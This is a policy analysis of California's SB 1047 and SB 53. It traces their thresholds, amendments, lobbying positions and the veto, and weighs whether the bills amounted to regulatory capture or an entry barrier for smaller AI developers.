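The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a new model as a "covered model" if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power. A company that gave a covered model further training (fine-tuning) became responsible for the result if that training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing power thresholds but not the dollar amounts, which would rise only with inflation. In June the Assembly committee's staff thought the most advanced models of the day used about a tenth of the computing power needed to qualify.

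The duties concerned "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, either from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model that acted with little human oversight and did what would be a crime if a person did it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

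Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse and be able to shut down every copy it controlled. It would also have needed a written safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for critical harm and when it would order a shutdown. It would have had to publish the protocol with trade secrets removed and give the attorney general the full version on request. Before release, it would have had to assess the model and put safeguards in place. It could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

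From 2026, each developer would have had to hire an outside auditor every year. The bill also required a senior executive to sign an annual statement of compliance and the company to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. These included the theft of a model's parameters and a model acting on its own in a way that raised the risk of critical harm. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have had to check the identity of customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model.

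Employers could not punish employees for taking concerns to the attorney general or the labor commissioner, even if the concerns were about models too small for the rest of the bill to cover.

Under the bill, the attorney general could sue for damages, an injunction and civil penalties. Civil penalties applied when a violation caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for a later one. The bill did not create a licence, and Wiener told a committee that developers would not need the government's permission to build or release a model.

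### How the draft changed

Legislators rewrote much of the bill. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists amended versions on 5 June, 20 June, 3 July, 19 August and 22 August, and there were others that spring. The changes show which objections the bill's author accepted.

| Provision | March | June, after the Assembly committee | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Same, with a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning |
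| Standard of safety | Developer rules out dangerous capabilities, or adopts safeguards | "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | "Reasonable care" against critical harm |
| Statement of compliance | Under penalty of perjury | Under penalty of perjury | Signed, but without the perjury clause |
| Outside audits | As appropriate | Compulsory from 2028, before release | Compulsory every year from 2026 |
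| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division | The division, under a five-member board | No division; a nine-member board and the attorney general |
| Published, uniform prices | Required | Required | Dropped |

The amendments of 5 June added the $100 million minimum, before the Assembly committee made its own changes. The minimum exempted any developer whose models cost less than that to train, so it makes little sense as a way to burden small rivals.

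The Assembly committee then took up a complaint from the California Chamber of Commerce about the draft's exemption for models that a developer could show to be harmless. The developer had to show this before training, when there was no model to test. The committee agreed that this was illogical and removed the exemption, so every developer of a covered model had to assess it. It also made audits compulsory. Open-source developers had objected that they could not switch off copies on other people's machines, so the committee required developers to shut down adapted copies only if they controlled them.

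The August changes mostly favoured the companies. Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* attributes them to "aggressive industry feedback", including Anthropic's. The changes removed the new regulatory division and all criminal penalties, lowered the standard to reasonable care, and restricted civil penalties. Axios says the attorney general could now seek penalties only after harm had occurred, but the bill also allowed them for an imminent threat and did not require harm for an injunction.

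The price rule also disappeared. It was the provision most clearly meant to help small companies against large ones, and its loss suited the cloud companies and the frontier labs. Incumbents gained from a weaker bill, which is the opposite of what entry-barrier capture predicts.

### The opponents and their reasons

Trade associations opposed the bill from the spring. In April, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill's requirements "confusing and infeasible" and said the federal government was already dealing with AI safety (CalChamber, 2024). On 8 May, the Software and Information Industry Association joined a letter to the Senate Appropriations Committee that made the same case for federal action (SIIA, 2024). By June, the chamber's allies included many groups with no obvious stake in frontier AI, such as the California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association,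 a traffic safety equipment group.

The associations based their argument for waiting on President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and the testing guidelines that federal agencies were writing under it. They warned that a separate California law would leave developers unsure which standard to follow. Lovely objected at the time that Republicans had promised to reverse the order, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The revocation weakens the associations' claim that the federal government was already dealing with the matter, though it doesn't show that they argued in bad faith.

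The chamber also objected that developers could face penalties for failing to foresee and block other people's harmful uses of their models. It said the state should regulate high-risk uses of AI instead of the technology itself. In Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*, the central question of the debate is whether the developer or the user is to blame when AI causes harm. The bill required developers to take reasonable care but did not make them responsible for every misuse. It excluded harms that a developer's own conduct had not caused or materially enabled.

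Investors campaigned more loudly. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* describes how Andreessen Horowitz set up a website urging voters to contact their representatives, and how the start-up accelerator Y Combinator organised a letter from young companies. The companies claimed in the letter that software developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse, which Wiener called "categorically false". At that point the bill still required companies to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, so an executive who knowingly lied to the state could have faced prosecution, but failing to foresee a misuse was not perjury.

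According to Transformer, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator both presented the bill as a ploy by the market leaders to create a "regulatory moat". Chinese writers would make the same regulatory capture argument about Anthropic two years later. But that July, in reply to a letter from Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz said the bill had met "open pushback and widespread concerns from nearly every major developer". Both claims could be true only if those developers were fighting a law that would protect them. Both investors also owned shares in OpenAI, which makes them less credible when they speak for small companies against large ones.

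Chamber of Progress, a trade association, told legislators that the bill would "entrench the largest incumbent players" because it treated new models more strictly than models adapted from existing ones. Transformer names it among the groups through which the major AI companies were opposing the bill, so it too was working to defeat a law that it said would help large companies. People other than lobbyists also suspected capture. Fortune (2024) reported a wider fear that AI rules would favour a few developers, and recalled that many people had distrusted Sam Altman of OpenAI when he asked Congress for regulation in 2023.

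In early July, an Assembly committee listed IBM as opposed to SB 1047, Google as opposed unless legislators amended it, and Meta as having concerns. By mid-August, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all publicly opposed the bill. OpenAI told Wiener that serious AI risks were a matter of national security and therefore for the federal government to handle. Meta's representative told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that SB 1047 was "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix", meaning that the company did not see how amendments could make it acceptable.

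*All Eyes on Sacramento*, Kohler's (2024) commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, reports that these companies all took their position because they predicted that rules on how models are developed, as opposed to rules on harmful uses, would slow innovation and make California and the United States less competitive.

Academics and politicians also opposed the bill. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that the shutdown duty would discourage developers from building on open models and would hurt university research. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, thought the science of AI safety was too immature to support such duties and wanted lawmakers to focus on present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. Nancy Pelosi and several other Californians in Congress also urged the state to reject the bill. Lovely points out that Andreessen Horowitz had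 backed Li's start-up, and that Lofgren had taken large donations from technology companies and had a daughter on Google's legal team. These ties are reasons to examine what the two women said, but they could have doubted the bill without them, and people with no such ties could share Lofgren's objection that the science was immature.

The bill's academic supporters included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for work on deep learning. Hinton wanted "legislation with real teeth", and Bengio called the bill a bare minimum. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with them and was Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed the bill. He wrote that Meta would be fine but that AI start-ups would die without open models.

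The companies were also divided internally. On 9 September, around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta backed the bill. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* quotes their statement that companies could feasibly test whether their most powerful models might cause severe harm. Signatories included Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, and Rob Keele, head of legal at xAI. They were a small fraction of the companies' staff, and some had already left. Still, the statement shows that a lab's official position did not represent the views of everyone who understood its models.

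| Party | Date in 2024 | Position and stated reason | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade associations, including CalChamber, TechNet and SIIA | From April | Opposed: a federal matter; unworkable duties; excessive liability | Senate Judiciary Committee |
| Y Combinator | By July | Opposed: criminal risk for developers; harm to start-ups | Transformer |
| Andreessen Horowitz | July | Opposed: less innovation and investment; a weaker United States | Andreessen Horowitz |
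| Google | July to August | Opposed unless amended, then publicly opposed: regulates development, not use | Kohler |
| Meta | July to August | Concerns, then publicly opposed: same reason as Google; too hard to repair | Los Angeles Times |
| OpenAI | August | Opposed: national security belongs to the federal government | Lovely |
| Microsoft | August | Officially neutral; preferred a national law | Lovely |
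| Anthropic | 23 July; 21 August | Support if amended; then benefits probably greater than costs | Kohler |
| Elon Musk, owner of xAI | 26 August | In favour: AI is a risk to the public | Axios |
| Lab employees, about 120 | 9 September | In favour: severe risks may come soon, and testing is feasible | Axios |
| Iron Workers; SEIU California | April; June | In favour | Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection |
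| Hinton and Bengio | From April | In favour: serious risks need binding rules | Senate Judiciary Committee |
| Fei-Fei Li; academics at the University of California | August | Opposed: harm to open models and research | Lovely |
| Lofgren, Pelosi and other members of Congress | August | Opposed: premature science; hypothetical risks (Lofgren) | Kohler |

Musk's support deserves the same scrutiny as the others' opposition. He called the decision to back the bill "a tough call". Axios notes that he had earlier asked for a six-month pause in AI development while continuing his own. He was also in litigation with OpenAI and might have welcomed a law that troubled it. But the bill would probably have imposed duties on his own company too, because xAI planned to train models large enough to be covered.

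### Anthropic's two letters

On 23 July Anthropic wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, the last committee to consider the bill before it reached the Assembly floor. Anthropic's position was "support if amended", a formal category in the California legislature for organisations that will back a bill only if it is changed.

Anthropic most wanted to change the draft's provision allowing the state to act against a developer for poor precautions before any harm had occurred. It preferred what it called deterrence. Developers would write safety plans as they saw fit, and the law would hold a developer liable if a plan that fell short of best practice materially contributed to a catastrophe.

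Suppose a lab skips testing whether its model could help someone make biological weapons. If nobody finds out until an attack, the lab could be sued under either the draft bill or Anthropic's version. If an employee reports the missing tests beforehand, the draft would let the attorney general go to court at once, while Anthropic's version would mostly make the state wait for harm to occur. Waiting is a serious drawback when the harm is mass death, because no payment can undo it and the damages may exceed what the company is worth. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which tests worked, so regulators who fixed the rules early might make companies spend their time on the wrong ones.

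This request would have lightened the duties of every developer the bill covered, including OpenAI and Google, so it was not an attempt to burden rivals. It did suit Anthropic in another way, because the company had already published a safety plan, which would probably have done well under a legal test that compared plans with best practice. Self-interest could therefore explain the letter, but mainly in the sense that Anthropic wanted looser rules.

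Lovely quotes a report in *Vox* that Anthropic's letter was a "major disappointment" to safety groups that had expected the company to welcome oversight. A researcher at one of the top AI companies told Lovely that colleagues who worked on safety seemed broadly to support the bill and were "annoyed with the Anthropic letter". That is a single anonymous impression, but it is consistent with the employees' statement in September. Wiener, however, said that his team liked most of the proposals, though he was reluctant to give up enforcement before harm occurred.

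Anthropic, like OpenAI and Google, was also a member of TechNet, one of the associations lobbying to defeat the bill. Transformer cautions that a company may belong to an association without agreeing with all its positions, and Anthropic's letter did differ from TechNet's flat opposition. Still, Anthropic's membership lent some support to a campaign against a bill the company said it might back.

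The Appropriations Committee passed an amended bill in mid-August. Anthropic got much of what it had asked for, including the limit on civil penalties. The final text also required courts deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care to consider the quality of its safety protocol and how that protocol compared with those of similar developers. But Wiener kept the annual audits, the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and the power to seek an injunction before harm occurred.

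On 21 August Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill was now much better and its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that Anthropic was not certain of this and still found parts of the bill worrying or unclear. Kohler quotes his warning that serious misuse of AI might be possible "in perhaps as little as 1-3 years", a reason not to wait for Congress.

Kohler calls this "measured support", which seems right. A week before the final votes, Amodei told the governor that the bill would probably do more good than harm, but did not urge him to sign it. Sending the letter had a downside for Anthropic, because it meant breaking with the associations and its largest competitors, but the company had already helped to remove the provisions it most disliked.

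### The votes and the veto

The Senate first passed the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. After the August amendments, the Assembly passed it on 28 August and the Senate approved the amended version a day later. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists the 48 Assembly members who voted yes, including Wicks. Wikipedia's article of the same name gives the August votes as 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate.

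The bill became easier on developers between May and August, yet the number of senators voting against it rose from one to nine. The companies and investors came out against the bill in those months, and their campaign may have changed some votes, but the number of senators in favour fell by only two.

Before the final votes, Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, the R Street Institute and other opponents had asked Governor Newsom to veto the bill, calling it "fundamentally flawed and mistargeted" even after the August changes. San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, had also come out against it.

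In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out models based only on their size and cost. He thought smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it imposed strict standards on even the basic functions of a large system, whether or not the system was used in a high-risk setting. He said any rule should be based on evidence about what AI systems can do and be able to adapt as they change.

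Some of this resembled the companies' case. The California Chamber of Commerce had told the Assembly in June that the state should regulate high-risk applications instead of the technology. But Newsom's worry about small models suggests a law covering more developers, which few of the bill's industry opponents wanted. He also rejected the argument that OpenAI and the trade associations had pressed hardest, saying that California had a role and might well need to act alone if Congress did not act.

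On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom said he would work on new safeguards with several experts, including Fei-Fei Li, a prominent opponent of the bill. Her selection shows that he trusted her, but not that her argument or Andreessen Horowitz's stake in her company was the deciding factor in the veto.

The evidence that lobbying mattered is much stronger for the amendments than for the veto. Anthropic's request is on record. Wiener then said he liked most of what it proposed, and a corresponding change followed within weeks of the request. For the veto, the evidence is only that opponents campaigned for it, Newsom issued it, and his reasoning partly overlapped with theirs. He could have reached the same decision on his own, or have listened mainly to Pelosi, who was neither an investor nor part of a lab. An override would have needed 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had received.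 CalMatters' *SB 1047* lists the bill as failed.

### The record against the four hypotheses

| Evidence | One incumbent interest | Two separate coalitions | Bootleggers and Baptists | One lab with the advocates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Possible only if labs directed them | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Positions | Contradicts | Fits best | Mostly contradicts | Fits partly, from late August |
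| Amendments | Contradicts | Fits | Contradicts | Fits partly |

The idea that the labs and the safety groups formed a single incumbent interest fits the evidence worst. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill the groups had proposed, and the changes that industry won weakened it. A lab that secretly wanted the bill would have taken a risk by opposing it in public, since the legislature or the governor might have listened. That makes it less likely that the opposition was a show to make the bill look tough.

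The bootleggers-and-Baptists account lacks a clear bootlegger. Microsoft was officially neutral, which makes it the best candidate for a company that let the bill pass. But it preferred a national law, and Transformer counts it among the companies that lobbied against the bill directly or through an association. Musk is another candidate because he openly supported the bill, but he did so only two days before the Assembly vote, and his company would have had to comply.

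Anthropic fits the fourth hypothesis only from 21 August. Before then it took a position between the two sides, asking for weaker enforcement while its trade association asked legislators to reject the bill. Critics who cite its later support as proof of entry-barrier capture have to explain why it first tried to lighten its competitors' duties as well as its own.

The contest over SB 1047 is best described as one between two separate coalitions, though each had a mixed membership. Lab employees and small AI companies joined the safety groups, while academics, members of Congress and ordinary business associations joined the large labs and their investors. Funding could complicate this picture, because a sponsor that takes independent positions may not be financially independent.

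The record also partly fits weakening capture, because large companies and their associations worked to dilute or defeat rules that would have bound them, and they succeeded. But the outcome counts as capture only if it also left the public worse off. Transformer cites polling in which 77 percent of Californians supported the bill, but public support doesn't show whether the bill's requirements would have prevented a catastrophe. Hinton and Li, who both knew the technology well, disagreed about whether the bill was worth having.

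## Could SB 1047 have helped the large labs that opposed it?

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, but it could still have helped them if it hurt their smaller rivals more. The large labs may have misjudged the bill or disliked it for other reasons. This is the strongest remaining argument for reading the bill as an entry barrier, and nothing the labs said in public can rule it out. Whether it holds depends on which companies would have had to pay to comply, which the bill determined mainly through its thresholds.

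### The thresholds

The California Legislature's final text had a computing test and a cost test, and a model had to meet both.

| Version | Newly trained models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Over 10^26 operations in 2024, or similar expected performance | Exempt from most duties |
| June, after the Assembly committee | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | At least 3 × 10^25 operations; no dollar minimum |
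| Final text, until 2027 | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | At least 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million |
| Final text, from 2027 | State agency sets the operations; $100 million minimum stays | State agency sets the operations; $10 million minimum stays |

The dollar amounts covered only computing power, not salaries or data, and were based on the average market price of renting it when training began. A company with its own cheap chips would have had to use that price, as would a start-up with a large discount from a cloud provider. The bill did not specify whether the cost of earlier or abandoned training runs counted.

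Wiener's February draft, which the Senate Judiciary Committee took up that spring, best fits the charge that the bill created a barrier to entry. It covered any model likely to perform about as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Because training methods improve, a start-up might have reached that level a few years later for a fraction of the price, and the bill would still have applied to it. The start-up could have claimed an exemption if its model would do worse on the relevant tests than another model whose developer had already ruled out dangerous capabilities, but it would have had to certify this to the state under penalty of perjury.

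In June legislators replaced the performance test with the $100 million minimum, so Wiener's bill no longer covered models that were capable but cheap. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, called this the big change that "severely weakens" it in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*.

### Three developers

Suppose a lab spends $150 million on computing power to train a model. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, the lab gets 1.5 × 10^26 operations and falls under the bill. At twice that price, it would get only 0.75 × 10^26 and would not be covered. A covered lab has to secure the model, publish a safety protocol, test for critical harm before release and pay an outside auditor every year. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the bill's text as archived by AGORA, also requires the lab to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. Civil penalties, which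 the bill capped at a share of the computing cost, could reach $15 million for a first violation and $45 million for a later one. The lab could also owe damages, which had no fixed limit.

A start-up that spends $20 million training its own model has none of these duties under the bill. Falling computing prices would not change that, because the start-up would still have spent less than $100 million, however many operations that money bought. The February draft might have imposed substantial duties on it.

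The start-up could more easily fall under the bill if it spends the $20 million on fine-tuning somebody else's covered model. At the price above, that buys 2 × 10^25 operations, which is below the fine-tuning threshold. If computing becomes half as expensive, it buys 4 × 10^25, which is over the threshold and makes the start-up a developer with the same duties as the large lab. Probably few start-ups would spend so much on fine-tuning, but the bill could have reached a fairly small company this way.

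The third firm spends $5 million fine-tuning an open-weight model. If the original model is too small for the bill to cover, nobody has any duties. If the original is covered, the firm has no duties because it spent less than $10 million, and the original developer was supposed to remain responsible for the adapted copy.

Read literally, the final wording of SB 1047 did not make the original developer responsible for a small firm's $5 million fine-tuning job. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) summarized the rule as making the original developer responsible for a fine-tuned copy, or "derivative", if the fine-tuning stayed within 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The gap looks like a drafting slip from August, since the June version had no dollar figure in this clause. A court would probably have closed it, because the bill told courts to interpret it liberally in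 line with its purposes. Either way, the bill would have cost the small firm nothing.

The direct costs count against the theory that the bill would have helped large labs by raising their rivals' costs, because only the large lab would pay them, not the two smaller firms. SB 1047 would have exempted nearly all the start-ups and university laboratories that Yao and Guo later worried about.

### What would compliance have cost?

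The estimates are poor on both sides. Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024) predicted that "substantial portions" of California's AI industries would close or leave the state. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, has this consultants' report on its website. The report gives no figure for what any developer would pay. Most of it describes the size of the industry, such as the $27.4 billion that Bay Area AI start-ups raised in 2023, which is not evidence of how much of the industry the law would drive away. Its figure of 111,259 jobs covers a broad category of research in the physical, engineering and life sciences, so many of those people presumably had nothing to do with AI. For its claims about start-ups, it relies on an interview with Anjney Midha published by Andreessen Horowitz, another opponent of the bill.

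Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* bases its guess about audit prices on a prediction market, where people bet on future events. The market gave an 81 percent chance that a developer could get an audit for under $500,000. Mowshowitz, who had set it up, said that very few people had traded in it and that auditing was not his field. For the lab in the first example, $500,000 a year is a third of one percent of its spending on computing power. The figure leaves out staff time, lawyers and any delay to a release, which might cost far more than the audit.

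California Insider reported an official estimate of up to $10 million a year, but that was the cost to the state.

If SB 1047 had directly created a barrier to entry, it would have been highest for the smallest labs above the threshold, including new companies trying to catch up with OpenAI and Google. There is no good estimate of the compliance cost, but suppose it were $5 million a year for every covered developer, ten times the audit guess. That would be about 3 percent of the computing budget of a lab spending $150 million, and 0.5 percent for one spending $1 billion. Even so, a company that can raise $150 million for one training run is unlikely to give up over another 3 percent.

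### Liability for other people's changes

Opponents had a better argument about open-weight models. Even the bill's allies shared part of the California Chamber of Commerce's worry about liability for other people's misuse. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), called the bill's requirements "not onerous" but expressed doubt about whether the fine-tuning threshold made sense.

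The original developer remained responsible for an adapted copy until someone else had put 3 × 10^25 operations of further training into it, nearly a third of what it took to train the smallest covered model. The staff pointed out that far less training can change a model's behaviour. According to leaked figures, GPT-4 had learned from about 13 trillion tokens (units of text). OpenAI said that a model's behaviour started to change after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about 65 million times less. Someone else could therefore alter a model with very little training and leave the original developer responsible for the result. The staff thought it unclear whether a developer could guarantee safety over such a range, and their remedy was to let the regulator change the threshold later.

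As amended in August, the bill would have required developers to take reasonable care, which is the ordinary standard in negligence cases and does not demand perfect foresight. They would have been liable only for harms that their own conduct had helped to cause. Fei-Fei Li's complaint that coders would have to "predict every possible use" of their models was therefore wrong about the final bill, and most of the coders she had in mind were below its thresholds anyway.

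But the developer chooses to release the weights. The bill required the developer's safety protocol to explain how the company tested for later modifications, which the bill defined to include removing the safeguards. A developer that released a dangerous model without such tests would have had little basis for blaming the person who adapted it.

The bill would also have voided any contract that shifted liability to people in exchange for access to a product. This would have protected a start-up using an open model from a licence that made it pay for the original developer's mistakes, but it would have removed an obvious way for the company publishing the model to limit its liability.

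### The shutdown duty

Li's other objection, that the shutdown duty would kill open-source AI, had some basis in the drafts. The February draft applied the duty to machines within the "custody, control, or possession of a person" but did not specify which person. The definition in the June rewrite exempted adapted copies outside the developer's control, but it also listed "a covered model" without that limit.

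Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) calls several of the opponents' claims false, but says the bill was more ambiguous about whether developers had to be able to shut down copies of open models they didn't control. The legislature settled this in August by adding "controlled by a developer" to the shutdown requirement. Under the amended bill, a company that had published its model's weights would only have to be able to shut down its own copies. Mowshowitz thought this amounted to a worrying special exemption for open models, because a dangerous model might be one that nobody could shut down.

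### Would companies have released fewer open models?

Yann LeCun warned that start-ups depend on open models, and Andrew Ng suspected that large companies want to get rid of those models. Together, these claims suggest how the bill could have hurt small firms without applying to them. If the developer of a large open-weight model decided that publishing it was too risky, start-ups that would have adapted it for free would have to pay for a closed model instead, bringing new customers to OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Wang Hanxing later made much the same argument about Anthropic and open-weight models.

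The bill's supporters said on their website, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, that a developer could still publish any covered model if it first tested the model and drew a reasonable conclusion about its risks. The bill also made an exception for publicly available information, so a developer would not have been held responsible for a model that only repeated what was in a library.

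Brookings acknowledges more openly that this reply has limits, since the bill would have made open release harder wherever a jury thought it careless to publish a dangerous model without restrictions. A jury might well have thought so, because a determined person could strip the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Brookings adds that ordinary negligence law may already make such a release unlawful, in which case the bill would have changed little.

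Mowshowitz thinks a company that cannot release a model with reasonable care should not release it, even if start-ups suffer. This position is coherent, but it means accepting that closed labs might gain. Whether that gain would be an acceptable side effect of safety rules or an unfair advantage depends on how dangerous the open models are, so judging the entry-barrier argument requires answering that technical question.

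### Could the thresholds have reached smaller firms?

Midha called the computing thresholds arbitrary and said that many start-ups would cross them as computers improved. He was right about the number of operations, but he ignored the fixed minimum training cost of $100 million, which was already in the bill when he gave the interview. Mowshowitz expected 10^26 operations to cost well under $100 million by 2027. If so, lowering the computing threshold would have brought no new models under the law, while raising it could have exempted some.

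Andreessen Horowitz also claimed in July that the bill applied to fine-tuning regardless of training costs. Brookings treats this as a misreading, which seems a little unfair. The bill's fine-tuning rules covered only versions of very large models, but the July text set no dollar minimum for them. As computing became cheaper, smaller and smaller companies would have been able to reach the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. The $10 million minimum that legislators added in August limited the problem.

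The problem could still have arisen more gradually, which was Ball's concern about fixed thresholds. If the leading labs come to spend billions on a model, a company that spends $100 million may be far behind them and still fall under the law. The bill required the agency to revise the computing threshold every year. The agency might have raised it enough to exempt such companies, or it might have decided that their models were still dangerous enough to regulate.

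### Meta

Meta was very large, but its open-weight strategy put it in a different position from OpenAI and Google. *SB 1047: AI Safety Regulation Gets Real, Part II*, an essay in the newsletter *Accountable AI*, defends the bill but argues that open models should survive. According to the essay, Meta would have been responsible for Llama 4 if the model was large enough, but not for versions that other people ran.

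This is right about the shutdown duty but too generous about the rest of the bill. The bill forbade a developer to release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause critical harm, so Meta would have had to consider other people's versions before releasing a model. OpenAI could watch how customers used its models, refuse a suspicious fine-tuning job or withdraw a model, but Meta could do none of this once the weights were out. An open model would therefore have carried more legal risk than an equally capable closed one.

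Meta therefore had a commercial reason to oppose the bill, and its campaign fits weakening capture better than any other version of capture. Meta may also have been right. According to the essay, Meta's lack of altruism does not make its case for open models wrong, since such models could limit the power of a few labs.

Meta is relevant to the entry-barrier reading because SB 1047 might have handicapped it as the main American supplier of free models. If so, OpenAI and Google had something to gain from the bill, but they still tried to stop it.

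### Why oppose a rule that might help?

Liability is the simplest explanation for the large labs' opposition. Google could easily handle the paperwork, but not a lawsuit after a catastrophe, and a rich defendant has more to lose than a start-up that would go bankrupt long before paying for $500 million of damage. Plaintiffs could also have compared the company's conduct with its published safety protocol. A lab might have expected to gain some customers from weaker rivals and still have judged that the legal risk outweighed the gain, in which case the bill would not have helped it on balance.

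A lab that preferred a federal law, as OpenAI said it did, could have opposed SB 1047 even if the bill would have helped it. The lab might have done better under SB 1047 than under no law, but better still under a national law that it expected to be milder or at least uniform. However, SB 1047 would not have applied where federal law preempted it, so a lab could have supported both. It might still have opposed the bill for fear that Congress would use a strict California law as its starting point.

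A large lab could also have opposed the bill because of the precedent it would set. Foley & Lardner (2024), another law firm, wrote that even if SB 1047 failed, it might serve as a model for legislators elsewhere. A company might accept one state's audits but fear further requirements from a dozen other states.

A lab may oppose a bill that would have helped it. But its opposition makes the charge of regulatory capture much harder to sustain, because a captured rule is one that the industry has shaped. If OpenAI and Google had gained from SB 1047 by accident after lobbying against it, that would not have been capture, though it might have created a competition problem for the public.

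### What the veto left untested

SB 1047 is unlikely to have ruined start-ups with compliance costs, because the final text exempted almost all of them and no agency could change that. It is even less likely that the large labs wanted the bill for this purpose, since they fought it and would have lost nothing by accepting the amendments that did most to protect small developers.

The indirect claim about open models is more plausible but unresolved. Because Newsom vetoed the bill, no jury ever decided whether publishing a powerful model was careless, and Meta never had to choose between releasing a covered model and keeping it closed. If Meta later moved away from open weights, that would not settle the question, since it could have commercial reasons unrelated to the bill. No one can know how the agency would have written its audit rules, either. The bill barred members of the board that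 approved those rules from having a financial interest in a regulated company. That would have blocked the crudest form of influence, but large labs would still have had the most experts to send to the agency's consultations.

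## Did labs and safety groups stay apart after SB 1047?

Most of the large labs opposed SB 1047, against the nonprofits that wanted it. Safety groups kept asking for binding rules in later debates, but the labs took different sides from one bill to the next. Anthropic backed a California bill whose requirements OpenAI wanted to meet by other means. The two companies then supported rival bills in Illinois, and within weeks both supported a third.

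### California's second attempt

After the veto, Newsom set up a working group on frontier models led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. In its June 2025 report, the group recommended that developers disclose more about risks, that the law protect whistleblowers and that outsiders check the developers' work. Scott Wiener's new bill, SB 53, included many of these recommendations, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

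SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, the figure SB 1047 used, and puts its heavier duties only on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also publish a summary of its risk assessment. Every covered developer must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an authority such as the police within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law doesn't forbid the release of a dangerous model. *What They Are Saying*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office, says the law also creates no new liability for harm that AI causes.

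Encode and Economic Security California Action, two of SB 1047's three sponsors, returned as sponsors, and the Secure AI Project replaced the third, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. More than fifty organisations registered support, including Redwood Research, the Future of Life Institute, unions, children's charities, the University of California and small AI companies such as Elicit. Anthropic was the only frontier lab to register a position.

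Two staff analyses from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) show how much the bill shrank between July and September.

| Provision | July, with the committee's amendments | September |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue that triggers the main duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
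| Who can change the definition of a covered developer | Attorney general | Legislature, on a state department's advice |
| Risk assessments of models used only inside the company | Published | Summarised for the state in confidence |
| Loss of control counts as an incident | If it causes death, injury or financial damage | If it causes death or injury |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks |

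The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says legislators made the September changes to address the opposition's concerns. Its staff also point out that the deleted audits matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation, so on this point legislators followed the industry's objections over the advice of the governor's own experts. This is consistent with weakening capture. The higher revenue threshold helped companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million, the ones an entry barrier would be meant to stop. For the smallest company that could owe it, a $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of revenue.

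### Who wanted what in SB 53

Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September, three days after the narrower text was dated. It told the committee that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". It said that without a law, competition might tempt labs to cut back their safety programmes and disclosures.

A critic could fairly call this self-interested. It fits what the former congressional staffer described to Wei and colleagues, a company asking the law to codify its own practices so that competitors can't undercut it. But Anthropic's letter said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar practices, and if that was accurate, the law would have burdened them little more than it burdened Anthropic. The letter also welcomed the exemptions for smaller companies. Dario Amodei gave a reason in KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs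 California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*: "We don't want to stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition". He also thought SB 53 could go further, though his company had waited for the weaker version before endorsing it.

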